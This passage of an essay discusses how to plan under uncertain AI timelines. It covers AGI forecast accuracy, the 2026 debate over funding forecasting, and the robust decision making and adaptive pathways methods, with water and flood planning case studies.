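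He had expected a gap between answering very hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Many people found this plausible, and benchmarks couldn't settle it because their questions already have answers. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the breakthrough. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but one correct prediction is weak evidence that he would be right about the date of AGI.

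### Forecasts of an arrival date

Anyone can score a forecast about 2026 in January 2027, but a forecast of when AGI will arrive is much harder to test because the years that pass without AGI provide little evidence about its accuracy.

In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually everything by January 2029. Suppose a colleague gave it 3%, and you think each of them is equally likely to be right. If the date passes without such an AI, the colleague will have given that outcome a 97% chance and Kokotajlo 72%, so your confidence in the colleague should rise from 50% to about 57%. If the AI does arrive by then, you should be about 90% confident in Kokotajlo, but you will no longer need a forecast of when it will arrive.

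People who are good at short-range forecasts disagree about the long range, so short-range accuracy does little to show which long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risks. In the AI 2025 survey, people who expected AGI before 2030 and people who expected it later scored about equally well. The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

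The wording of these questions can confuse even the people who run the surveys. Some of the panel's questions ask what panelists will believe in the future, because the panelists will judge the outcomes. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel, it misreported answers to one such question as the experts' own probabilities, then corrected the error after a critic pointed it out.

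The best-known arrival forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). Many readers took the title as a firm prediction. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 was their most likely single year at publication and that their median dates were somewhat later.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 until early 2025, 2028 when the scenario came out in April, the end of 2029 by August, and 2030 in early 2026. In April 2026 he brought it forward by about a year and a half, and in November the team revised its forecast again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

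These changes are small compared with the width of his distribution, and a forecaster should revise his forecast when he receives important news. But they are large enough to disrupt plans based on the median. A charity that planned this way might have dropped a four-year program in January 2025, revived it a year later and dropped it again in November 2026.

The team has also graded the scenario against events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, and by August the team's estimate was 70% to 90%. The grade depends a lot on what they count. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. AI's speedup of software research was well behind the scenario, mainly because the team had since lowered its estimate of the starting speedup. METR's task lengths were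 growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the team's published curve, which contained an error.

A more elaborate model did not protect them from surprises either. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two ways of estimating when AI will automate coding, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that both agreed with the old method, and the team said they felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. The team calculated that this meant AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of that had been less than 4%.

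METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the overall speedup, so the model may have been less wrong than it looks. Still, the agreement between the three methods in August was weaker support than it appeared, because the same few people had chosen the inputs for all of them.

Other forecasters doubt the November dates. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR measured the automation of AI research. He argues that most people with long timelines already accept that this could happen but expect progress to slow afterward, for instance because AI companies will struggle to collect data in other fields. METR's finding does not address whether that slowdown will happen.

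Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, examines the tasks AI completes in real work at OpenAI and Google. He finds that extrapolations of METR's trend give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios for the original *AI 2027* scenario are above 100. So within one month, the same group's forecasts looked much too slow by one measure and much too fast by another. More spending on either measure would not settle which one matters for transformative AI.

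### The dispute over forecasting grants

The essay *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* started a long public argument in 2026 about whether charitable funders had spent too much on forecasting. The essay put the total at nearly $100 million, including tens of millions for the Forecasting Research Institute and millions a year for the forecasting platform Metaculus. Other money went to training, software, and Manifold, a play-money prediction market.

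People disagreed about the yearly figure too. One person replied that it was perhaps $10 million from funders concerned with AI and the long-term future, and only if you count *AI 2027* and METR. The essay's author thought it was closer to $25 million, depending on what you include.

The essay argues that funders began with a tool they liked and went looking for problems it could solve. If forecasts were so useful, the author says, more money would have gone to teams answering important questions and less to platforms. A speculative grant can be worth making even if it will probably fail, but a funder who makes many of them has to stop paying for those that don't work. The author compares forecasting with charities that can point to hens freed from cages or lives saved from malaria. He also suspects that people keep funding forecasting because it is fun and has become part of effective altruist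 culture.

Some of this is too demanding, because research groups and think tanks rarely have results as easy to count as hens, and the institute's chief executive said such organizations were the right comparison. He also conceded that he had been underwhelmed by how well typical experts and superforecasters predicted AI capabilities, and he wanted the institute to identify the people whom decision-makers should trust. Another participant noticed that his defense was almost entirely about AI, and argued that forecasting should therefore have to compete with everything else in the AI safety budget, which is a harder test. The institute accepted that comparison.

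A staff member at Founders Pledge, a charity that has made many forecasting grants, thought people were arguing about several different things. He distinguished research that makes forecasts more accurate, platforms that spread forecasting, efforts to get important institutions to use it, and forecasts produced as a public good.

He thought further work on precision was probably not worthwhile, because he knew of no important institution that would act differently on a 63% forecast than on a 65% one. This fits the calculations in which AI risk funders gained almost nothing from small changes in their timelines. Prediction market platforms would probably survive without charitable grants. The essay reports that they already trade about $500 billion a year and that commercial investors have put billions into them.

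The case for institutions adopting forecasting rests less on the forecasts themselves than on the process of making them. Founders Pledge paid to start a forecasting practice at an international security think tank. Almost everyone its staff member interviewed beforehand expected the main benefit to come from writing clear questions and bringing disagreements into the open. They may well be right, but good planning exercises also do these things, so this benefit gives a funder little reason to prefer forecasting to other kinds of preparation.

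Public measurement can take very little time. Lifland, who helps run the annual AI forecasting surveys, spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 one and guessed that other people spent 20 to 60 more. The surveys are supposed to show whether AI is moving faster than people expected and which forecasters are most accurate, and he said they were never meant to guide important decisions directly. Even with so little work involved, he found the decision to repeat the survey borderline. He was more enthusiastic about long investigations such as *AI 2027*, because he thought their main value was in new ways of thinking about the problem, not specific numbers.

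AI may soon make many paid forecasts unnecessary. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. In spring 2025 they had won by 20 points. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems have probably also caught up with skilled humans on the Forecasting Research Institute's own test.

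The institute's chief executive expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. If he is right, a funder who can wait a year or two should be reluctant to pay for large human panels on short-range questions. With cheaper forecasts, she could ask hundreds of narrow questions about her own plans, and the answers would often be more useful to her than a date for AGI. She would still have no way to tell whether an AI's date for AGI was more accurate than Kokotajlo's.

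### The same argument in climate science

Climate scientists had a very similar argument in 2009. In *Revolution in Climate Prediction is Both Necessary and Possible*, Jagadish Shukla and colleagues called for a large international effort with computers about a thousand times more powerful than those in use. They reasoned that governments would have to adapt region by region, and that existing models were too coarse to show what each region would face.

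Suraje Dessai, Mike Hulme, Robert Lempert and Roger Pielke Jr. took the other side in *Do We Need Better Predictions to Adapt to a Changing Climate?* They argued that planners did not need accurate predictions before they could adapt, though they did not object to climate research itself. Better models could not remove all the uncertainty, because some of it came from natural variability and from how much people would choose to emit. Planners also had to consider more than climate. A water utility with a perfect rainfall forecast would still not know how many customers it would have in 40 years. They recommended looking for plans that would work acceptably across a wide range of climates.

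Governments went on to pursue both better climate forecasts and adaptable plans. Britain published detailed climate projections in 2009, with probabilities for each 25-kilometer square of the country. The European Union later started Destination Earth, which runs global climate models on a much finer grid. Flood planners in London and the Netherlands adopted plans they could adjust as the sea rose.

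The thousandfold increase in computing power also came, with the world's fastest computer in 2022 about a thousand times as powerful as the fastest in 2008. Yet one of the field's most important numbers, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, proved very hard to estimate precisely. Scientists put it at 1.5 to 4.5°C in 1979, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave the same likely range in 2013. By 2021 the panel had narrowed this to 2.5 to 4°C, mostly because of temperature records, evidence about ancient climates and studies of clouds. Estimates from the newest models varied more than those from the previous generation.

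This only partly tests what Shukla's group proposed, since they mainly wanted better regional predictions, and finer models do represent storms and heavy rain more realistically. Weather forecasting also strongly supports their case. Since about 1980, satellites, faster computers and better ways of combining observations have extended the useful range of forecasts by roughly one day per decade. Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right and can adjust their models. People who forecast AI benchmarks could improve in a similar way, though more slowly because they get far fewer results to learn from.

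## Robust decision making: testing plans against many futures

Robert Lempert, one of the four researchers who argued in 2009 that planners could adapt without better climate predictions, had been developing an alternative to relying on predictions at RAND since the 1990s. It grew out of a dispute there over combat simulations, which came to a head during the Falklands War. In April 1982 a British fleet was sailing for the South Atlantic, and everyone knew which forces each side had. RAND researchers who distrusted the simulations challenged the colleagues who ran them to predict how the war would go. The modelers declined, saying their simulations provided insight rather than predictions. The skeptics wondered what they could learn from a model if nobody trusted its predictions.

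Lempert and his colleagues found another use for such models, looking for the weaknesses in a plan. An engineer may not know how much rain will fall in 2040, but she can work out how dry it would have to get before her reservoir ran out. They called the method *robust decision making*. A *robust plan* does acceptably well across many plausible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

### How the method works

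The people involved in a decision start by listing the uncertainties they can't control, the options they can choose from, and the measures they will use to judge success. Analysts then work out how these are related, usually by building a computer model that calculates the results of one option under one set of assumptions. The participants don't have to agree on how likely each assumption is, and optimists and pessimists can both insist on including the futures they expect.

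In this method, a future consists of one value for each uncertainty on the list. Ten uncertainties with five possible values each give almost ten million futures, so analysts test a sample. In a climate policy study published in 2000, Robalino and Lempert used a model with 30 uncertain inputs. They used a search algorithm to find 1,611 futures that differed as much as possible but still matched the history of economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000. Across these futures, emissions in the middle of the twenty-first century varied by up to a factor of ten.

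The analysts then run every plan through every future and score the results. They often use *regret*, a plan's shortfall from the best plan for that future. If u(a, s) is again the payoff of plan a in future s, and b stands for any available plan:

Regret(a, s) = max_b u(b, s) − u(a, s)

One method, *minimax regret*, is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses it to rank climate policies across 100 model structures. Another, *robust satisficing*, is to set a standard for "good enough" and count the futures in which each plan meets it. Lempert's group usually prefers robust satisficing because a single extreme future can decide the result under minimax regret.

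The next step is *scenario discovery*, in which analysts look for a short description of the futures where a plan fails. Suppose the four-year program to write AI safety standards fails in 100 of the 500 futures they test. They notice that it often fails when transformative AI comes within four years and the leading developers refuse to share information. Both conditions hold in 80 of the 500 futures, and the program fails in 60 of those.

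- *Coverage* is the share of all failures that the description captures, in this case 60 out of 100, or 60%.
- *Density* is the share of the futures fitting the description that are failures, in this case 60 out of 80, or 75%.

Dropping the condition about developers might widen the description to 150 futures, including 90 of the failures. Coverage would rise to 90%, but density would fall to 60%, so the description would include many futures in which the program works. Analysts usually use an algorithm to search for good descriptions. A common one starts with all the futures and repeatedly trims a thin slice from the range of one uncertainty, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the density of failures. People then decide how much coverage to give up for a description they can understand and use.

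Once planners know where the plan fails, they can try to repair it by adding options, running the new plans through the same futures, and comparing each plan's cost with the number of failures it prevents. They should also look for futures that would change their minds. Robalino and Lempert concluded that a carbon tax combined with technology subsidies was more robust than a tax alone, after varying only some of their 30 inputs. They then had an algorithm search the rest for a counterexample. The search ran for most of the time they were writing the paper and found none.

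### A California water agency

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing area of Southern California. In 2005 it got just over half its water from a local groundwater basin, a third from imports, and about 1% from recycling. It planned to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use more than sixfold by 2025. The agency was confident the plan would work if the climate stayed the same, but it hadn't considered what would happen if the climate changed.

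RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how Lempert, David Groves and their colleagues tested the plan. They adapted an existing simulation of water supply and demand to the region. Climate scientists combined 21 global models and estimated that by 2030 summers would warm by 0.1 to 2°C, while winter rain and snow could rise by about 10% or fall by as much as 20%. The team also varied how quickly rainwater would seep into the groundwater basin, how much water new housing would use, how climate change would affect imports, what supplies would cost, and whether the agency would meet its recycling targets on time.

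They measured success by the cost of supplying water over 35 years plus the cost of any shortages. They priced shortages at about two and a half times the current cost of imported water, roughly what the agency would have to pay for extra imports in a drought. They counted a plan as failing if the total exceeded $3.75 billion, about 20% more than the agency would expect to spend if all its assumptions were correct.

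The plan did well if the climate stayed the same or became wetter, so the team focused on 200 futures with less rain and snow. If the agency followed its plan without changing it, costs went over the limit in nearly 120 of them. In one of those futures, supplying the water cost $3.4 billion and shortages added $1.9 billion.

Scenario discovery showed that high costs were likely only when three things happened together: rain and snow declined a lot, climate change severely reduced imports, and less water seeped into the groundwater basin. This finding was more useful to the agency than a general warning about climate change because the agency could monitor all three conditions and look for measures that would help when they coincided. Storing water for dry years helps in a temporary drought, but not if the region becomes permanently drier.

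The team compared the original plan with eight alternatives. Four added measures immediately and then stayed fixed. The other four also allowed the agency to expand conservation and storm water capture later if its five-year average reserve fell below a set level.

| Plan | Futures over the cost limit, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Original plan, never changed | Nearly 120 |
| Original plan, with later additions if reserves fall | About 30 |
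| Some measures now, with later additions if reserves fall | Fewer than 30 |
| All measures now, never changed | Almost none |

Being ready to change course prevented about three quarters of the failures that occurred under the agency's original plan. For this agency, fixed plans that acted early prevented even more, whether they did everything at once or only added conservation right away.

Acting early was also cheap because the agency expected conservation and local supplies to cost less than imports. It mainly required staff time and political effort, which the model didn't include. The agency used the results to argue for more aggressive measures with its partners. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* reports that the agency's regional wholesaler has used similar methods to test its long-term plans since 2010.

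The 120 failures don't mean that the original plan had a 60% chance of failing, because the team deliberately left out the wetter futures and didn't say how likely each drier one was. To judge whether the extra measures are worth their cost, a reader still needs some idea of how likely the region is to become much drier.

### Sprint, Build and Flexible

With only three plans and two futures, the hypothetical AI safety organization can apply the same method by hand. If AI comes soon, Sprint has the highest payoff, with Build 9 lower and Flexible 3 lower. If AI comes late, Build has the highest payoff, with Sprint 8 lower and Flexible again 3 lower. So the largest regret is 8 for Sprint, 9 for Build and 3 for Flexible. If the organization requires a payoff of at least 6, only Flexible is good enough in both futures.

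Flexible is also the plan the organization would pick by expected value if it gave "soon" a 40% chance, but robust decision making lets it choose the plan without agreeing on that number. A staff member who puts the chance at 35% and a colleague who puts it at 60% can both support Flexible.

The conclusion depends on there being only two futures. Suppose there is a third, in which governments write lasting rules for AI within 18 months and adopt whichever testing standard is finished first. Under Sprint, the organization finishes its standard in time and scores 12. Under Flexible, it is still halfway through and can't spend its remaining money fast enough, so it scores 2. Build scores 1.

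| Rule for choosing | With two futures | With the third future added |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest maximum regret | Flexible (3), Sprint (8), Build (9) | Sprint (8), Flexible (10), Build (11) |
| Best worst-case payoff | Flexible (7), Sprint (4), Build (1) | Sprint (4), Flexible (2), Build (1) |
| Most futures with a payoff of at least 6 | Flexible (2), Sprint (1), Build (1) | Sprint and Flexible (2 each), Build (1) |
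| Expected value, with the third future at 5% | Flexible (8.2), Build (7.6), Sprint (6.4) | Flexible (7.9), Build (7.3), Sprint (6.7) |

Flexible now loses under two of the rules and ties under another. It still has the highest expected value unless the probability of the third future is more than about 15%. But Sprint would still be the best plan by minimax regret even if that probability were one in a million, because the rule doesn't use the probabilities of the futures on the list.

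The exercise is still useful. The organization has learned that Flexible is vulnerable to a short period in which governments make lasting decisions, and it can try to fix that, for example by writing a rough testing standard now and keeping it up to date. It has also learned that it would help to forecast whether such a period has more than a 15% chance of occurring in the next 18 months. That question is much narrower than when AGI will arrive, and someone can check the answer within two years.

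### What AI governance has tried

Most work applying the method to AI so far consists of proposals. Max Reddel's series *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, which began as a 2022 conference talk, explains the method to AI governance researchers and sketches how they could use it. Reddel would build a simulation in which AI developers, regulators and members of the public each follow their own rules and react to one another. The uncertainties could include how much computing power AGI needs, how many secret projects exist and how willing the public is to push back. The policy options include audits, licenses for developers and monitoring of the chip supply. Researchers would measure results such as harm from AI systems, the pace of progress and the cost of complying with the rules.

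An algorithm would then search for policies that do well in the worst futures, keeping any that could not be improved on one measure without doing worse on another. Researchers would test those policies again in tens of thousands of other futures, and decision-makers would make the final trade-off. Reddel describes the examples as very rough and preliminary, and the series doesn't include a working model.

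A 2026 proposal on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, suggests building a shared model that think tanks could adapt, or a consultancy that would adapt it for them. Its author wants think tanks to prepare for specific events, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. They could decide in advance which officials to approach and which policy to offer, depending on who was about to take office. The author knew of nobody doing such modeling for AI governance and was unsure whether think tanks would have time to use it. Organizations relying on the same model might also all overlook the same problem.

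*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests that governments work out which capabilities they need for a range of AI crises, as the US Federal Emergency Management Agency already does for disasters. The full list would cost far more than any government could afford, so the paper recommends choosing capabilities that are useful in many futures or that protect cheaply against the worst ones. It names robust decision making as a way to choose them. People who rely on contested assumptions also tend to end up deadlocked or overconfident, which *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* gives as another reason to test policies this way.

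The model is the hardest part to transfer from water to AI. The Inland Empire team could start from a well-tested simulation because engineers understand how water moves through pipes and aquifers. Robalino and Lempert's economic model was less reliable, but they could at least discard any future that failed to reproduce 50 years of history. Nobody has comparable evidence for how a licensing rule would change AI developers' behavior, or how much an additional safety team would reduce the chance of a disaster. Without that evidence, a model could run 10,000 futures and get the same relationship wrong in all of them.

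Even in established fields, building a good model costs more than many organizations can afford. AI coding tools should make the programming much cheaper, but people will still have to decide what goes into the model. A small AI safety group could probably get much of the benefit from a table of five plans and 20 futures that its staff fill in by hand. They would have to say why they expect a plan to work in each future, and would quickly see which cells they disagree on.

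Sarma and colleagues suggest planning for the more difficult futures as a shortcut, because the resulting tools often work well in easier ones too. This was true for the Inland Empire agency, whose preparations for a drier climate also saved money if the climate didn't change. The shortcut fails for the hypothetical AI safety organization, because preparing only for AI that comes soon means choosing Sprint, the worst plan if AI comes late.

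### Whether probabilities come back in

Robust decision making is supposed to help people who can't agree on probabilities, but philosophers have asked whether it avoids using them. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) point out that counting futures looks a lot like using a probability distribution.

If 100 futures are equally likely, a plan that is good enough in 80 of them has an 80% chance of being good enough. Someone who always prefers the plan that is good enough in more futures is therefore choosing as if the futures were equally likely and only being good enough mattered. Jonathan Rosenhead and his coauthors acknowledged this in 1972, in one of the earliest papers on robustness as a rule for making decisions.

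Equal weights are hard to defend because they depend on how the analyst divides up the future. With the third future included, Sprint and Flexible are each good enough in two futures out of three. If the organization splits "late" into "2040s" and "2060s", with the same payoffs in both, it has learned nothing new about AI, but Flexible is now good enough in three futures out of four and Sprint in only two.

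Minimax regret avoids this problem, because listing a future twice doesn't change any plan's largest regret. But it is very sensitive to whether an unusual future is listed at all, and deciding which futures are plausible enough to list already requires a rough judgment about probability. Water planners can justify their range of rainfall with 21 climate models, but AI planners have no such help in deciding whether to include AGI next year, AGI in 2150, or a worldwide ban that lasts for decades.

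Mogensen and Thorstad consider a possible reply, which applies when an analyst tests plans against rival probability distributions instead of individual futures and counts the distributions under which each plan has a good enough expected value. On one view of evidence, the evidence is too vague to support precise probabilities, so none of these distributions is the single correct one. The weight an analyst gives to a group of distributions is then not the probability that the group contains the correct one. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how convincing this is, partly because researchers who use the method often describe probabilities as unknown, which implies that correct ones exist. The reply fails for the usual version of the method, which tests plans against futures, because exactly one future will happen.

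In practice, analysts can bring in probabilities at the end. Robalino and Lempert mapped which policy was better for each combination of two probabilities, one for severe climate damage and one for the market failures that make subsidies useful. People with different beliefs could use the map to see whether their disagreement affected the choice. In the original AI safety example, the only probability is the chance of "soon", and Flexible is the best plan across the middle of the range. Analysts still have to estimate probabilities, but the method can show that a rough estimate is enough.

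### Why settle for good enough

Choosing a plan that is good enough in most futures seems to need a justification when it might be possible to find one that is best in most futures. Mogensen and Thorstad offer a justification based on voting. They treat each probability distribution that fits the evidence as a member of a committee, and count how many members support each plan. This gives the whole committee a say, whereas a planner who uses only her best guess lets one member decide, and one who looks only at the worst case lets the most pessimistic member decide.

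If every member votes only for the plan it considers best, similar plans can split the vote. Suppose 60% of the committee prefers combining a carbon tax with subsidies and 40% prefers a tax alone, so the combined policy wins. If someone then divides it into versions with large and small subsidies, each may get 30%, and the tax alone wins with 40%. This is a serious problem in policy analysis because almost any plan can be divided into variants. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which each member can support every plan it finds acceptable, so both versions of the combined policy could still beat the tax.

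This defense works only if "acceptable" means the same thing whatever other plans are available. Lempert's group usually defines it by regret, so adding a new plan can change the ranking of the old ones. In the example with two futures, the AI safety organization might also consider spending everything on shares in one AI company, which pays 18 if AI comes soon and nothing if it comes late. This plan fails under minimax regret because its largest regret is 12. But adding it leaves Flexible 11 short of the best plan if AI comes soon, while Sprint's largest regret is still 8. Under minimax regret, the organization should therefore switch from Flexible to Sprint, even though it would not choose the new plan. If "acceptable" meant a payoff of at least 6, Flexible would still be the only plan that is acceptable in both futures.

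For this reason Mogensen and Thorstad recommend a fixed standard. Lempert and his colleagues had defended regret because it helps officials avoid choices that will later look foolish compared with the alternatives. This is an advantage for officials, but it matters less when the worst outcome is a global catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect that nobody could have prevented made Earth uninhabitable, every plan would have zero regret, even though the outcome would be a catastrophe.

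Someone has to choose the fixed standard, though, and the choice can determine which plans qualify. In the original example, Sprint and Flexible are both good enough in both futures if the floor is 4, but no plan is if the floor is 8. Mogensen and Thorstad also accept that approval voting may not be the best way to combine the committee's views. They show that it has an advantage over voting for a single favorite, but other voting systems avoid fixed standards and might do better than either.

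They add that nobody knows whether robust decision making leads to better long-term results. The method is fairly new and the decisions it informs play out over decades, so researchers have mostly studied how people use and perceive its tools. Critics complain that forecasting has few documented successes. Robust decision making has a clearer record of influencing plans, at least in water management, but nobody has yet shown that those plans turned out better.

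### What robustness can cost

An organization that insists on robustness may give up a lot of expected value. If it has good reason to think there is only a 10% chance of AI coming soon, Build has an expected value of 10.9 and Flexible only 8.8. Choosing Flexible because it has the smallest maximum regret would reduce what the organization could expect to achieve by 19%. It might accept that loss to limit its worst-case regret, but it should know how large the loss is.

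Rules that consider only the worst case can have even greater drawbacks. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods used in climate economics, concludes that choosing the plan with the best worst-case outcome is often too conservative. For AI, the worst case may be so bad that every plan does terribly in it. A small difference between plans in that future would then outweigh large differences in all the others.

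A plan can also be robust because it is mediocre everywhere. Suppose the AI safety organization finds a fourth plan, perhaps a general training course for government officials, that has a value of 6 in all three futures. It is the only plan that reaches the floor of 6 in every future, and its largest regret is 6, lower than Sprint's 8, so a planner using either rule would choose it. But if the third future has a 5% chance, the plan's expected value is 24% below Flexible's. A planner who looked only for robustness could easily fill her budget with projects that are hard to criticize but never achieve very much.

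Robust plans can be aggressive. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* finds that allowing for errors in the models favors cutting emissions faster. The study limits how much expected value it gives up by applying minimax regret only to the choice between models and using ordinary expected value for uncertainties within each model.

AI planners could treat rival forecasters in the same way. Suppose an organization trusts two forecasters equally, one of whom gives "soon" a 60% chance and the other 10%. It can calculate each plan's expected value under both forecasts and then compare the plans' largest regrets, which are 6.3 for Sprint, 2.4 for Build and 2.1 for Flexible. Flexible still has the smallest, but by much less than in the original comparison, which treated "soon" and "late" as simply possible and gave 8, 9 and 3. Using the forecasters' probabilities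 shows that Build is nearly as safe a choice as Flexible.

### When every plan fails

Sometimes no available plan is robust. In the Colorado River Basin Study, which the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states completed in 2012, planners tested the river's existing management against 23,508 possible futures. They designed four packages of measures, including conservation, desalination and wastewater reuse, which managers would introduce as conditions got worse. The most ambitious packages cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year in the drier futures, and in many futures they weren't enough. A follow-up study found that if there was about a 30% chance of a severe decline in the river's flow, the region would probably need more radical changes, such as new ways of pricing and trading water.

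The range of possible futures for AI is much wider than the range of flows in a river. A plan that works if AGI arrives in 2028 under two American companies may have almost nothing in common with one that works if it arrives in 2060 under a dozen governments. In the most dangerous futures, where AI systems escape human control within a year or two, every plan an organization can afford may fail. Regret would then be close to zero for every plan, so it does little to reveal the failure. Testing the plans against a fixed standard would reveal it, but wouldn't help the organization choose between them.

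The Colorado planners learned from these failures that choosing more carefully among the existing measures wouldn't solve the problem. They could still adopt the measures that appeared in several packages and were worthwhile in most futures, while looking for new options for the driest futures. An AI safety funder who finds that every plan fails if AI comes within two years is in a similar position. She may get more from paying people to invent an emergency plan for that case than from another attempt to estimate how likely it is.

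## Adaptive pathways: fixing in advance what will trigger a change of plan

Some of the plans tested for the Inland Empire water agency included a rule for adding measures later if the agency's reserves fell too low. The agency could follow this rule without forecasting the year of the next long drought, as long as it kept measuring its reserves and was ready to build when they ran low.

Planners watch indicators like that reserve, which they call *signposts*, to tell whether a plan's assumptions still hold. A *trigger* is the signpost value at which they begin a prepared change of plan. With adaptive pathways, planners choose signposts and triggers for a series of changes, decades ahead if necessary. People who disagree about AI timelines could use the method too, because someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 can still agree on what to do if AI systems start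 finishing month-long projects by themselves.

### How the method works

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues built the method from two earlier ones in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). Planners first state their objectives precisely, for example as a flood safety standard. They then look for each possible action's *adaptation tipping point*, the conditions under which it no longer meets the objectives. If a dike protects a town until the sea has risen by 50 centimeters, its tipping point is a rise of 50 centimeters. An engineer can work that out without knowing how fast the sea will rise.

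The speed of the rise affects only when the dike stops being good enough, which the researchers call its sell-by date. Analysts estimate this date by simulating the action in many scenarios. A rough estimate is enough, such as that an action should last about 50 years but could fail as early as year 40 or as late as year 60.

Next, the planners map what they could do after each tipping point. The result looks like a subway map, where each action is a line that ends when the action stops working. In an example from Haasnoot and colleagues, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and planners can then switch to one of four actions. Actions A and D work for the next 100 years in every scenario. Action B lasts only about five years before planners must switch again. Action C also lasts 100 years, except in one scenario, where they would have to switch to A, B or D.

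The map has nine routes, and a scorecard compares their costs and side effects. Action B makes sense only if five more years are worth paying for. Action C is a gamble that the bad scenario won't happen. The planners can reasonably take that gamble if A or D will still be available later, so they should check whether choosing C would rule out either of them.

They then choose the signposts and triggers. A trigger has to come before the tipping point to allow for the *lead time*, which is the time between deciding on a response and having it in working order. Suppose the town needs 15 years to plan and build a higher dike, and the sea is rising by 5 millimeters a year. The sea will rise another 7.5 centimeters in that time, so the trigger should be at 42.5 centimeters.

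The prepared response can be a small measure that protects the existing plan, a correction to that plan, or a full reassessment if the analysis behind the plan has clearly become invalid. Some triggers are favorable developments. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, include opportunity tipping points, where a new action becomes possible or attractive. In AI safety, one such point would be the arrival of AI systems that people could trust with alignment research.

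Finally, the planners start the actions that are needed now, including those that keep later options open, such as reserving land for the higher dike. They then monitor the signposts and postpone the other actions until a trigger is reached.

Nobody can easily prove that adaptive pathways produce better results than ordinary planning. Haasnoot and colleagues quote an older RAND-style argument that proof would require running a competing plan in parallel. They tried their method on a model of water management in the Rhine delta and concluded only that it deserved more testing and use. The Thames Estuary offers a longer record, but it is a single case.

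### The Thames Estuary plan

In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan for protecting London and the Thames estuary until 2100. The flood defenses protect 1.42 million people and £321 billion worth of homes, according to the agency's 10-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021).

The best-known defense is the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London. Its operators close the gates when a high tide could spill over the walls upstream. As the sea rises, they will have to close them more often, leaving less time for maintenance and making the gates less reliable. The agency has therefore set a limit of 50 closures a year on average, which is the tipping point for relying on the present Barrier and walls. Raising the walls upstream would postpone it, because the operators could leave the gates open during higher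 tides.

The Environment Agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defenses and the number of people at risk. According to its *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency reviews them every five years and updates the plan every ten. The reviews change when each round of work will happen, but not how high it will raise the walls. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, the sea rose by an average of 1.4 millimeters a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimeters a year from 1990 on.

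The number of closures in a single year would be a poor signpost. The Barrier closed 50 times in 2013–14, more than a fifth of all its closures since 1982, but averaged about four closures a year in the other years. Planners who reacted to the annual count would have been alarmed in 2014 and relaxed soon afterward.

So the agency uses projections. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a model that simulates future closures many times with different sea levels, storm surges, river flows and tidal cycles. Largely because of its results, the agency brought the deadline for raising the upstream walls forward from 2065 to 2050. This is a much clearer case of a forecast changing a decision than anything the forecasting organizations have been able to make public. The agency could use the forecast because it had already set a limit of 50 closures a year and decided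 how it would respond.

The table shows how the main dates have moved. The 2023 dates come from the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, and the last column comes from press reports in August 2026.

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 update | 2026 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise walls downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 | No new date |
| Raise walls upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 | Some officials doubt it is feasible |
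| Choose how to upgrade or replace the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 | Possibly very soon |
| Have the new or upgraded Barrier working | 2070 | 2070 | 2050 to 2060 |

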